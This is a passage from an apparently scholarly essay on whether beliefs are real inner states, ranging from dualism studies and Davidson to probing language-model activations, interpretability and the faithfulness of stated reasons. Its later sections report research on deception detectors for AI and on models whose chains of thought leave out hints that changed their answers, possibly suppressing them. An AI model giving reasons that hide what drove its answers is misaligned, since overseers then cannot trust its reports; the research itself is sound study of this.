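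The result with fast answers fits Fiala and colleagues' view that an automatic process favours dualism and reasoning corrects it. The result is harder to explain on Bakker's view. If people see beliefs as exceptions because they know nothing about the mechanism, map-reading should seem exceptional too, since it involves many beliefs and reasons.

But the ranking depends on the question. Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, asked participants which mental traits on a list would appear in an exact physical copy of a person and which would survive into an afterlife. In the analysis of 56 people's answers, traits involving knowledge or belief were less likely than others to appear in the copy and more likely to persist after death. By this measure, beliefs, which are Bakker's main concern, seemed the least physical.

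Berent's *How to Tell a Dualist?* (2023) found that people thought knowledge was more likely than sensation or emotion to survive death, but no more likely to appear in a copy of the person's body. They also expected innate traits to survive, which a simple belief in a separate soul doesn't explain. Berent concludes that dualism is a "soft" bias, which competes with other biases and shapes people's judgments only in some contexts. The studies support this conclusion better than they support any single ranking of mental states by how separate from the body they seem. People tend to set parts of the mind apart from the body, but which parts depends on what the researcher asks.

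### Davidson on rationality and law

Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that there is a real difference between mental and physical explanation, and that it has nothing to do with missing information.

Suppose the woman tells her neighbour that she expects rain and then hangs out her washing. He will try to make sense of both. Perhaps she thinks the rain will hold off until evening, or perhaps she was joking. As he learns more, he may revise his view of any of her beliefs, guided throughout by what it would be reasonable for her to think. A physicist measuring the current in one of her neurons doesn't adjust the reading by that standard. Davidson argued that because mental and physical descriptions are held to different standards, no strict law could connect them, a thesis he called the anomalism of the mental.

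From this he drew a surprising conclusion:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision makes an arm move.
2. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both.
3. There are no strict laws in mental terms.
4. So the law must cover the mental event under a physical description, which means that the mental event is also a physical one.

If Davidson is right, minds are exceptional only in how people describe them. The woman's decision is an event in her brain, and physics applies to it as to everything else. But nobody could replace "she decided" with a physical description and keep the connection with what was reasonable for her to do.

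The philosopher Jaegwon Kim and others objected that this makes it hard to see how the mental side of an event could matter. If the strict law is only about neurons, then the event's being a decision seems to contribute nothing to the arm's movement. Davidson's account also can't rest on the lack of strict laws alone, because geologists have no strict laws about earthquakes either, and nobody thinks earthquakes are exceptions to nature.

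Davidson's appeal to rationality identifies something that geology lacks, but it is probably not what makes minds seem exceptional to most people. Standards of reason apply far more clearly to mathematics and map-reading than to love, yet in Cruz and Mata's experiments it was love that people tended to place in the soul. Davidson was not trying to explain popular opinion, though. His argument competes with Bakker's because it gives a reason why descriptions of thought might never translate into descriptions of mechanism, even for someone who knew everything about the brain. Bakker would reply that judging what is reasonable is one more shortcut. That may be so, but even a complete theory of how the neighbour makes such judgements wouldn't settle whether the woman had good reason to expect rain.

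### Mary and the red rose

Chalmers defends the simplest rival explanation, which is that experience seems to be an exception because it is one. He accepts that scientists can explain how a brain tells red from green or directs attention. The hard problem, as he calls it, is to explain why any of this comes with a feeling. He thinks no physical theory can do so, because experiences have nonphysical properties.

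One of his arguments uses a story that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black and white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she goes outside and sees a red rose. If the physical facts were all the facts, she would have nothing left to learn, but it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. Physicalists often reply that she has only found a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, just as someone might know all about H₂O without realising that it is what she drinks.

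Berent tested how ordinary people react to the story. In one experiment, some people read about Mary and others about Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for the colour of roses who takes a crash course in the science of colour. The 57 people in the analysis rated how far the new experience would transform the woman they read about and whether it would show up in a brain scan. They thought seeing red would transform Mary and show up in her scan, but they didn't expect either effect when Susan learned the science. In another experiment, with 29 people in the analysis, a rose appeared to Mary either in plain view or too briefly for her to notice. Participants thought the conscious experience was more likely to show up in her brain, and those who found it more transformative tended to be surer of this (a correlation of 0.51).

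Berent argues that if people found Mary's experience important because it wasn't physical, they should have expected it to show up less in the scan. But Chalmers thinks that laws of nature connect experiences with brain states, so he would expect Mary's scan to change. A person can believe that experiences and brain states always go together without believing that they are the same thing. Berent acknowledges that her assumptions about how readers would react go beyond what Chalmers claimed. The experiments are useful evidence about what people find important in the story, but they barely affect his argument.

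### Whether explaining an intuition discredits it

Fiala (2012), in *Explaining the Explanatory Gap*, argues that if one of these psychological accounts is correct, the feeling of a gap does not justify concluding that physical theories leave out facts about consciousness. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

A psychological explanation doesn't by itself discredit a belief, because true beliefs have such explanations too. For example, a psychologist's explanation of why someone believes there is a table in front of her will mention the table, and she wouldn't have the belief if the table weren't there. But an intuition loses its value as evidence when people would have it whether or not it was true.

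Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let *E* be the hypothesis that minds are exceptions to mechanical explanation, and let *I* be the fact that they seem to be:

> Pr(*E* | *I*) / Pr(not-*E* | *I*) = [Pr(*I* | *E*) / Pr(*I* | not-*E*)] × [Pr(*E*) / Pr(not-*E*)]

Suppose a woman gives *E* a 10 per cent chance before she considers the intuition, which makes the odds 1 to 9. She thinks minds would certainly seem exceptional if they were, and would have only a 10 per cent chance of seeming so if they weren't. The intuition then multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 9, so she should think *E* about 53 per cent likely. Then she reads Bakker and becomes sure that minds would seem exceptional in either case. The intuition is no longer evidence either way, so she goes back to 10 per cent. If she instead gives Bakker's account an even chance of being right, she ends up at about 17 per cent.

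So a debunking argument can take away support for *E*, but it doesn't show that *E* is false. In this example, the woman's probability falls back to where it started, but no lower. Similarly, Aristotle would have seen no shift in the stars whether or not the Earth moved, so what he saw was no evidence that it stood still. Astronomers needed other evidence to show that it moved. Bakker likewise needs evidence from outside his theory to show that minds are mechanical.

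Berent (2024) also argues, in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, that intuitions about consciousness can't be trusted to show what it is, because they change from one story to another while consciousness itself doesn't. When philosophers describe a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, experience seems separate from the body. When people think about Mary, it seems bodily. The argument would be strong if these two intuitions conflicted, but someone who agrees with Chalmers can consistently hold both that a zombie is conceivable and that Mary's experience would show up in a scan.

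Defenders of Chalmers can also say that his case doesn't depend on intuition. He argues that physical theories describe how things are arranged and what they do, and that no such description implies that anything feels a certain way. The debunker will answer that his confidence in that claim comes from imagining zombies and finding nothing wrong with the idea, which is the reaction psychologists want to explain. The psychological evidence gives people a reason to rely less on what they find conceivable, but it isn't yet strong enough to settle whether they should ignore it.

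### From reasons to pain

Closer To Truth's *the bat and the ghost* distinguishes an older problem from a newer one. Seventeenth-century thinkers couldn't see how a mechanism could think, which encouraged them to put a ghost in the machine. The newer problem is why there is something it is like to be a certain kind of creature. Thomas Nagel introduced this problem in the 1970s with the example of a bat.

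Descartes thought that no machine could arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. Programs now do this, and people can at least see how a mechanism might reason, even if they disagree about whether these programs understand anything. No comparable invention has made it easier to see how a mechanism could feel pain. As Bakker would expect, thought once seemed exceptional partly because nobody could imagine a mechanism for it. That gives us only limited reason to predict that feeling will stop seeming exceptional too.

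Bakker's account explains choices better than it explains pain. If he is right that a choice seems uncaused because people lack information about its causes, nothing is left to explain, since we can understand what happened without assuming the choice was uncaused. Lack of information could also explain why a toothache doesn't seem to be made of neurons, but it doesn't explain why the tooth hurts.

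Illusionist philosophers such as Keith Frankish reply that the brain represents pain as having a feeling that no physical thing could have, and that there is no further fact about how the pain feels. On this view, once we explain why people say and think that pain has such a feeling, there is nothing left to explain. Many people find this absurd, because with pain the appearance seems to be what matters. Although a mirage of an oasis provides no water, someone who seems to himself to be in agony has good reason to want an anaesthetic. Berent says that her experiments can't show whether consciousness itself is an illusion.

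Even if Bakker is wrong about pain, he could still be right about beliefs. If pain couldn't be explained mechanically, that alone would be no reason to think that beliefs couldn't be either, because a belief needn't feel like anything. The woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain even while she is looking for her keys and thinking about lunch.

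## Whether anything inside a brain or a network does the job of a belief

The word "belief" can name an internal state only if such a state exists. Nobody can yet identify a person's belief that it will rain by examining their brain. Some philosophers have looked for beliefs in artificial networks instead, because researchers can inspect every connection in them.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology", which sets out what to look for in a brain or network. They argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separable, meaningful and individually causal, a combination they called propositional modularity. Beliefs are separable if people can gain or lose them one at a time, as when someone forgets that the car keys are in the refrigerator but remembers everything else about her kitchen. They are meaningful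 if each is about something. They are individually causal if one can produce an action while another, which would have justified the same action, plays no part, as when a woman expects rain but takes an umbrella only because it belongs to her sister.

### Sixteen sentences about animals

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether each of sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", was true. It had sixteen input units for the coded proposition, four hidden units, and one output unit. The training procedure compared each answer with the right one and adjusted the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce the error. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

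They then looked for a part of the network that stored only "Dogs have fur" and found none. The network had just 68 connections, and most of them helped to produce many different answers. They also trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no part common to both stood out as the store of the original sixteen. If the networks had stored propositions like sentences on a list, the second would have differed only by one extra entry. It also made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused an answer, because the network used the same small set of weights for every proposition.

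They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in people has the features that folk psychology attributes to beliefs, and so there are no beliefs. They did not claim to know that human memory works this way.

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they should have compared patterns of activity rather than individual weights. He cited NETtalk, a network that other researchers had trained to turn written English into speech sounds. Copies that started with different random weights still had different weights after training. But when researchers grouped the patterns of activity in the hidden units by similarity, they got much the same groups from each copy, with vowels separate from consonants. Networks can therefore share an organisation that comparing their weights one by one would not reveal.

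Clark's reply works better for passing thoughts than for lasting beliefs. A pattern of activity ends when the network moves on to its next input, but even when the woman is asleep, she still believes that umbrellas keep water off. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky looked for something more permanent in a mathematical analysis of the weights. Whether a network has learned "Dogs have fur" depends on all its weights together, and in a simple network one can work out the condition they must satisfy. One set of weights can satisfy sixteen conditions at once, just as the number 42 is even, greater than ten and divisible by seven. Each proposition therefore has its own corresponding condition. But since the same weights satisfy all the conditions, it is hard to see how one belief could cause an answer while another did nothing.

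A third reply is that beliefs need not be modular. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a network can have beliefs and goals even if nobody built it around them. A pattern theorist would agree, because pattern theories give more weight to the network's answers than to how it stores them.

### What people store

Ramsey, Stich and Garon relied on the claim that ordinary people think of beliefs as separate inner causes. Fodor used the same claim to argue that beliefs exist, and Churchland used it to argue that they don't. Curry finds no good evidence for the claim and points out that Fodor stipulated it.

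Curry distinguishes people's theories about the mind from what they do when they attribute beliefs. When his niece freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong, he explains this by the girl's belief that her mother loves her unconditionally. He may only be fitting the confession into a pattern in which the girl tells her mother everything important, feels safe with her and expects forgiveness. People can explain the confession this way even if their theory is that beliefs cause people to act. If Curry is right, beliefs could exist even if every brain worked like the network that judged sentences about animals.

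But Curry's argument is about how people think of beliefs, and he leaves open whether brains contain the states that Fodor described. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think brains do contain them. In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), they propose that to believe something is to store a structured mental representation of it. The representation counts as a belief because people acquire, keep and revise it according to certain psychological regularities.

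Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues reported one such regularity in 1990. They taught people invented words with sentences such as "A monishna is a star", and told them a moment later whether each sentence was true or false. Sometimes participants were interrupted by a tone they had to respond to. The interruptions made them more likely to misremember false sentences as true, but not to misremember true ones as false. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement as they understand it and need a further step to reject it.

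A list of someone's dispositions would include this error without explaining why it goes in one direction. That direction would make sense if people store a sentence first and mark it as false only afterwards. The effect may not be general, though. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found that it disappeared when learning that a statement was false would be informative. Even where the effect occurs, it shows only that the sentence left some trace in memory, and that trace could be as hard to separate from other memories as one proposition is from the others in the weights of Ramsey's network.

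The two arguments are compatible, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't need ordinary people to share their theory. But if both are right, brains contain stored representations that guide behaviour, and the neighbour may be talking about something else when he says what the woman believes.

Brain scans haven't settled the question. Dewhurst notes that neuroscientists often take their categories from everyday life, as when they use a reading task to look for the region responsible for reading, and that these categories match brain regions poorly. But this mismatch is weak evidence about any single belief, since the smallest area a typical scan can distinguish contains many thousands of neurons.

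### Reading a proposition from a network's activity

Researchers can look much more closely at a language model than at a brain. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers suggests looking for a model's current judgements in its activations and its standing beliefs in its weights.

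To find out whether activations carry information about truth, researchers can train a probe, a simple program that takes the activations as its input. They give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, record its activations, and adjust the probe until it can tell the two groups apart. A common kind of probe uses this formula:

> Pr(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights the probe learns, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, and adds *b*. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

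Suppose there are only two activations, their weights are 1 and −1, and *b* is zero. "Paris is in France" produces activations of 3.2 and 0.9, so the total is 2.3 and the probe gives a 91 per cent probability that the statement is true. "Rome is in France" produces 1.1 and 2.8, for a total of −1.7 and a probability of 15 per cent. If the probe also does well on statements outside its training set, the activations contain information about truth.

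However, the model may not use that information. To check, researchers can change the activations while the model is running. In the example, they could lower the first activation for "Paris is in France" by 2 and raise the second by 2, which brings the total down to −1.7. If the model then answers questions as though Paris were outside France, the activations that the probe reads affect the model's answers. If the answers stay the same, the probe is reading information that the model doesn't use.

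Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind from 2023, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Using probes, they could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network's moves fit the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it was trained to distinguish the tiles of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network may therefore represent "my tile is on e4" more directly than "a black tile is on e4", so researchers can attribute the wrong content to a state even when a probe succeeds.

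Fodor's argument from success lacked evidence from changing a belief directly, since nobody had done that. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that an agent controls its actions only if states such as beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. In an artificial network, researchers can test whether a candidate state makes that difference by changing only that state.

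### Standards for calling a state a belief

Several groups have looked for representations of truth inside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces how philosophers influenced this work. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, in a paper called "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such probes generalised badly, since a probe trained on ordinary statements could fail on statements containing "not". They also objected that a state carrying information about truth isn't a belief unless it drives behaviour in a suitable way. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with better sets of statements and with interventions that made a model treat false statements as true and vice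 versa.

In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly tracks the truth where the model could be expected to know it | It is no better than chance on well-known facts |
| Coherence | The model's verdicts on related propositions fit together | It rates "it will rain" and "it won't rain" as both very likely |
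| Uniformity | The model represents truth in the same way across subjects | One pattern works for cities and an unrelated one for chemistry |
| Use | The model's behaviour depends on the state | Changing the state leaves its answers the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets these criteria, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. Treating this as a matter of degree seems sensible, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly accurate or coherent either. The criteria also make Lewis's idea of a near fit more precise, although they don't specify how near the fit must be.

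Accuracy is the most awkward of the four because researchers train a probe on which statements are true in order to find out which ones the model takes to be true. If most of the training statements are well known, the probe may have learned to detect what is commonly said. To tell the difference, researchers would need cases where the model is wrong and the probe's output matches the model's mistake.

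Probes mostly read temporary activity, but researchers have also tried to find stored facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it produced "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name, then restored the originals in one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer had a large effect. When they changed the weights there, the model said the tower was in Rome and advised people to fly to Rome to see it.

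The researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, perhaps an association that runs in one direction from a particular name. Changing one fact had some of the consequences expected of the separable belief that Ramsey, Stich and Garon failed to find, but Chalmers notes that the change was fragile. When the prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the altered model didn't name the Eiffel Tower.

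### When a description is true of a mechanism

People identify a belief largely by what it does, so anyone who claims to have found one in a brain or a network needs to know when a description of what states do is true of a mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose causal abstraction as the test in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

They illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and apes. The child sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs are matched or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one is matched. For example, a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. An obvious method is to check the first pair, check the second, and compare the two results, *B*₁ and *B*₂.

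Suppose a network gets the right answers. It uses this method, according to the test, if there is a translation between the network and the method that still works when someone interferes with the network:

> τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

*L* is the network, *H* is the method, *i* is a change to the network, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the method. "Run" gives the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the method's. So changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the method and running it.

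Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that illustrates this. Two of its units compare the objects in the first pair. If each object is coded as 0 or 1, one unit subtracts the second code from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both units are therefore at zero when the objects match, and exactly one is on when they differ, so together they represent *B*₁. Suppose both pairs match and the network answers "yes". A researcher then switches on one of the two units. This corresponds to setting *B*₁ to "different" in the method, which then gives "no". If the network's answer also changes to "no", and the network and the method agree after every other such change, *B*₁ names something the network uses to reach its answer.

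In one network that learned the task for itself, Geiger and others found no set of units that matched *B*₁. They found a match only after rotating the axes along which they measured the network's activity, because the relevant state was a direction across many units. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could have missed such a state, since inspecting units or weights one at a time would not reveal it.

However, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if every translation is allowed, then under fairly modest assumptions any network that solves a task counts as implementing any method of solving it. Someone could then "find" a belief in a network when it really came from the translation, just as a person with a complicated enough code can find any message in a page of random letters.

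Geiger and colleagues accept that even a strange translation describes real ways to control a network, but they think a good explanation should also predict what will happen in new cases. If a child has a state that represents sameness, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the puzzle with arrows as soon as she sees them. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues found that causal variables located with simple, linear translations helped predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. A claim about belief would be much more convincing if researchers could identify the state from one set of sentences and then use it to predict behaviour those sentences didn't cover.

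A belief must also be able to be false, but it is hard to establish that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the three-step method except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows an odder method that counts the pair as matched, in which case it has made no mistake. To call the answer a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler description even though the odder one fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the simpler one. For example, simpler descriptions may predict more, or a larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it. Interpreters in Dennett's account make a similar choice when they treat some of a person's behaviour as noise.

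### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants to go beyond single propositions. The long-term aim of his programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, is "thought logging", in which a second system would list an AI system's main beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

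A list of active concepts would be much less useful. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition wouldn't be enough, because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

The programme revives Lewis's 1974 question of how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about any person, but engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about an artificial network. They still lack a complete theory of which facts make it true that a system has a particular belief.

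Current methods each provide part of a log. A probe can detect a proposition, but only one that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations so that only a few features are active at a time, can find features that nobody was looking for. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But that feature represents a concept, not a proposition that can be true or false. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to propositions the same year, with probes that identified names and countries in a text and then matched those that belonged together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds no established method that works as well for goals.

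There may also be no single correct list of a model's features. Researchers find more or fewer features depending on choices such as the size of the autoencoder, and Williams and colleagues question the common assumption that one way of dividing a model into features must be the true one. They think different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model or understanding how it generalises. If so, how many beliefs a model has could depend partly on how someone describes it, which Dennett would accept more easily than Fodor.

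Chalmers avoids some disputes by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. This is convenient for engineers who want to predict a system. But a log of generalised attitudes wouldn't by itself show that a model has beliefs in the everyday sense.

### Roles, contexts and unknown goals

Even a good probe is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem at Google DeepMind, where the researchers needed examples of a model saying something it didn't believe in order to test a lie detector.

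One existing test casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which the test would count as dishonest. But the model also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the incident had happened or was trying to fool anyone. When asked to stop role-playing after prompts from this test, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

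Smith and colleagues had a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, although strong evidence or unusual prompts could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen", because it no longer believed otherwise.

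People change their minds too, but rarely because of one sentence at the start of a conversation. A woman who thinks at breakfast that it will rain will usually still think so at the bus stop, so her neighbour can predict what she will do in one place from what she does in another. With a language model, a belief inferred from one conversation may not carry over to the next.

Goals are also uncertain. When a dog heads for the kitchen, an observer can guess that it wants food and infer that it expects to find some there. In the experiment with the food trucks, observers knew that the student wanted lunch and had only three possible favourites. Nobody has such a short list for a language model, so its behaviour may fit many combinations of belief and goal. In an ordinary conversation it acts only by producing text, so an observer can't compare what it says with what it does. Smith and colleagues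 suggest that models which write software or do other tasks would provide more evidence, though their behaviour would also have more possible explanations.

Looking inside the model can sometimes help. If two combinations of belief and goal predict the same answer, a well-tested probe might provide evidence for one of them. But researchers usually train probes on plain statements of fact, and they can't assume that the same activations represent the same thing when the model is playing a spy. They also can't easily create a belief to test the probe on. One method is to train a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true. Stewart Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that this sometimes failed to implant the belief, and that it worked less well for implausible claims.

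### Beliefs written in a file

*AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, whose designers avoided much of this difficulty by writing the beliefs down. Each combines a language model with files that record, in ordinary sentences, what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans.

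*AI Wellbeing* argues that these agents satisfy even demanding theories of belief. The sentences in the files meet Fodor's conditions because they can be true or false, they help cause what the agent does, and an observer can predict the agent by reasoning from them. They seem to meet Lewis's definition as well, because the designers built the system so that its stored sentences would do what beliefs and desires do according to the platitudes of folk psychology. The files also have the modularity that Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for, since a programmer could delete the line about the party without changing any other line.

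Some functionalists would still disagree. If human psychology defines what a belief is, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, then an agent that stores and revises its sentences very differently from humans may have no beliefs. Others will say that the file is more like a diary than a memory. But Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who constantly relies on a notebook has beliefs that are partly in the notebook, and anyone who accepts that has little reason to deny that the file can hold beliefs.

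The files also hold only a small part of what guides the agent. It sends invitations even if no file contains the fact that guests can't come to a party they haven't heard about. That knowledge is in the language model's weights, where it is as hard to pick out as "Dogs have fur" was in the 1990 network. Because the designers modeled the files on folk psychology, the agent's success shows that a machine can work roughly as people say minds do, but it is not evidence that brains work that way.

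## Whether stated reasons match what moved the decision, in people and in language models

Even if researchers found a state in the woman's brain that did everything people say a belief about rain does, they would still have to find out whether she could report it correctly. The reason she gives her neighbour for taking the umbrella may not be what moved her to take it. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches the factors that changed the decision. To measure faithfulness, experimenters have to know at least one cause of the decision without relying on anyone's account of it, and the surest way is to introduce that cause themselves. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now do it with language models.

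### Stockings and photographs

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

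Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things. In other experiments, they compared participants' accounts of what had influenced them with the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. The accounts and the guesses were very similar, including when both were wrong, which suggested that the participants were guessing too.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position probably affected the choice only indirectly. If a shopper handles the pairs from left to right and the last seems a little finer, she may choose it for that reason. "The knit is better" would then be a true report of the immediate cause of her choice, though it leaves out the earlier influence of position. She would still be wrong to deny that position made any difference.

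In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had preferred it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13 per cent of these trials, and a generous count that included later suspicions came to about a quarter. When they didn't notice, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

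Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. It is a case of confabulation, in which someone sincerely gives an account of himself that isn't based on what happened. The earrings can't have caused the original choice, so at least some of these reasons came from the photograph in front of the participant. But he had first been wrong about which face he chose, and the reasons he gave for his real choices may have been better. The researchers saw little difference between the two sets of reasons in how specific or confident they were, which is worrying because a listener couldn't have told from the answers alone which ones were confabulated.

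### Interpreting oneself

In his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers used findings like these to argue that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions with the same ability they use to read other people's minds. In his view, this ability has access to what a person perceives, feels in her body, pictures and says to herself, but not to the beliefs and decisions themselves. When the woman finds the words "better take the umbrella" going through her head, she interprets them much as her neighbour would if she had said them aloud, but so quickly that she seems to know her own mind without interpretation.

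Carruthers draws on research with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters flashed the instruction "Walk" so that only the right half of one patient's brain would receive it, and he got up and started to leave. When they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half, which controls speech, had no information about the instruction, but he answered without any sign of guessing. Carruthers concludes that feeling that we know our reasons directly is poor evidence that we do.

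Like Bakker, Carruthers thinks that people know their own minds partly through cues. But he also thinks that beliefs are real inner states, and that people often interpret themselves correctly. On his account, people usually know their own minds better than observers do because they can draw on their inner speech and mental images as well as their behaviour. So experiments in which people explain themselves badly support his theory, which is also consistent with experiments in which they do it better than observers.

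### Hints in a prompt

A language model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before giving an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published an experiment similar to the stocking study. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their chains of thought gave other grounds for the choice and didn't mention the pattern.

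Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

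*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to all reasoning models.

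How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, models acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time. Young also describes a study of logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The rate for harmful hints alone would be a very misleading guide to how often the model disclosed hints in general.

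These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. That is possible, but a final answer is usually a short summary, and a keyword count can't distinguish hiding something from leaving it out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

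### What an omission shows

Newell and Shanks's point about the stockings has a counterpart for language models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Too much happens in a network while it produces an answer for any paragraph to include it all. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still describe other things that affected the answer.

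They tested this on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed to mention it. They then sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of *k* would mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 explanations, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. Taking more samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

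Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, but a simple calculation suggests a less comforting way to read it. If each explanation had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The figure can be nearly 90 per cent even if individual explanations leave out the professor 87 per cent of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the professor's influence, but most users read only one explanation.

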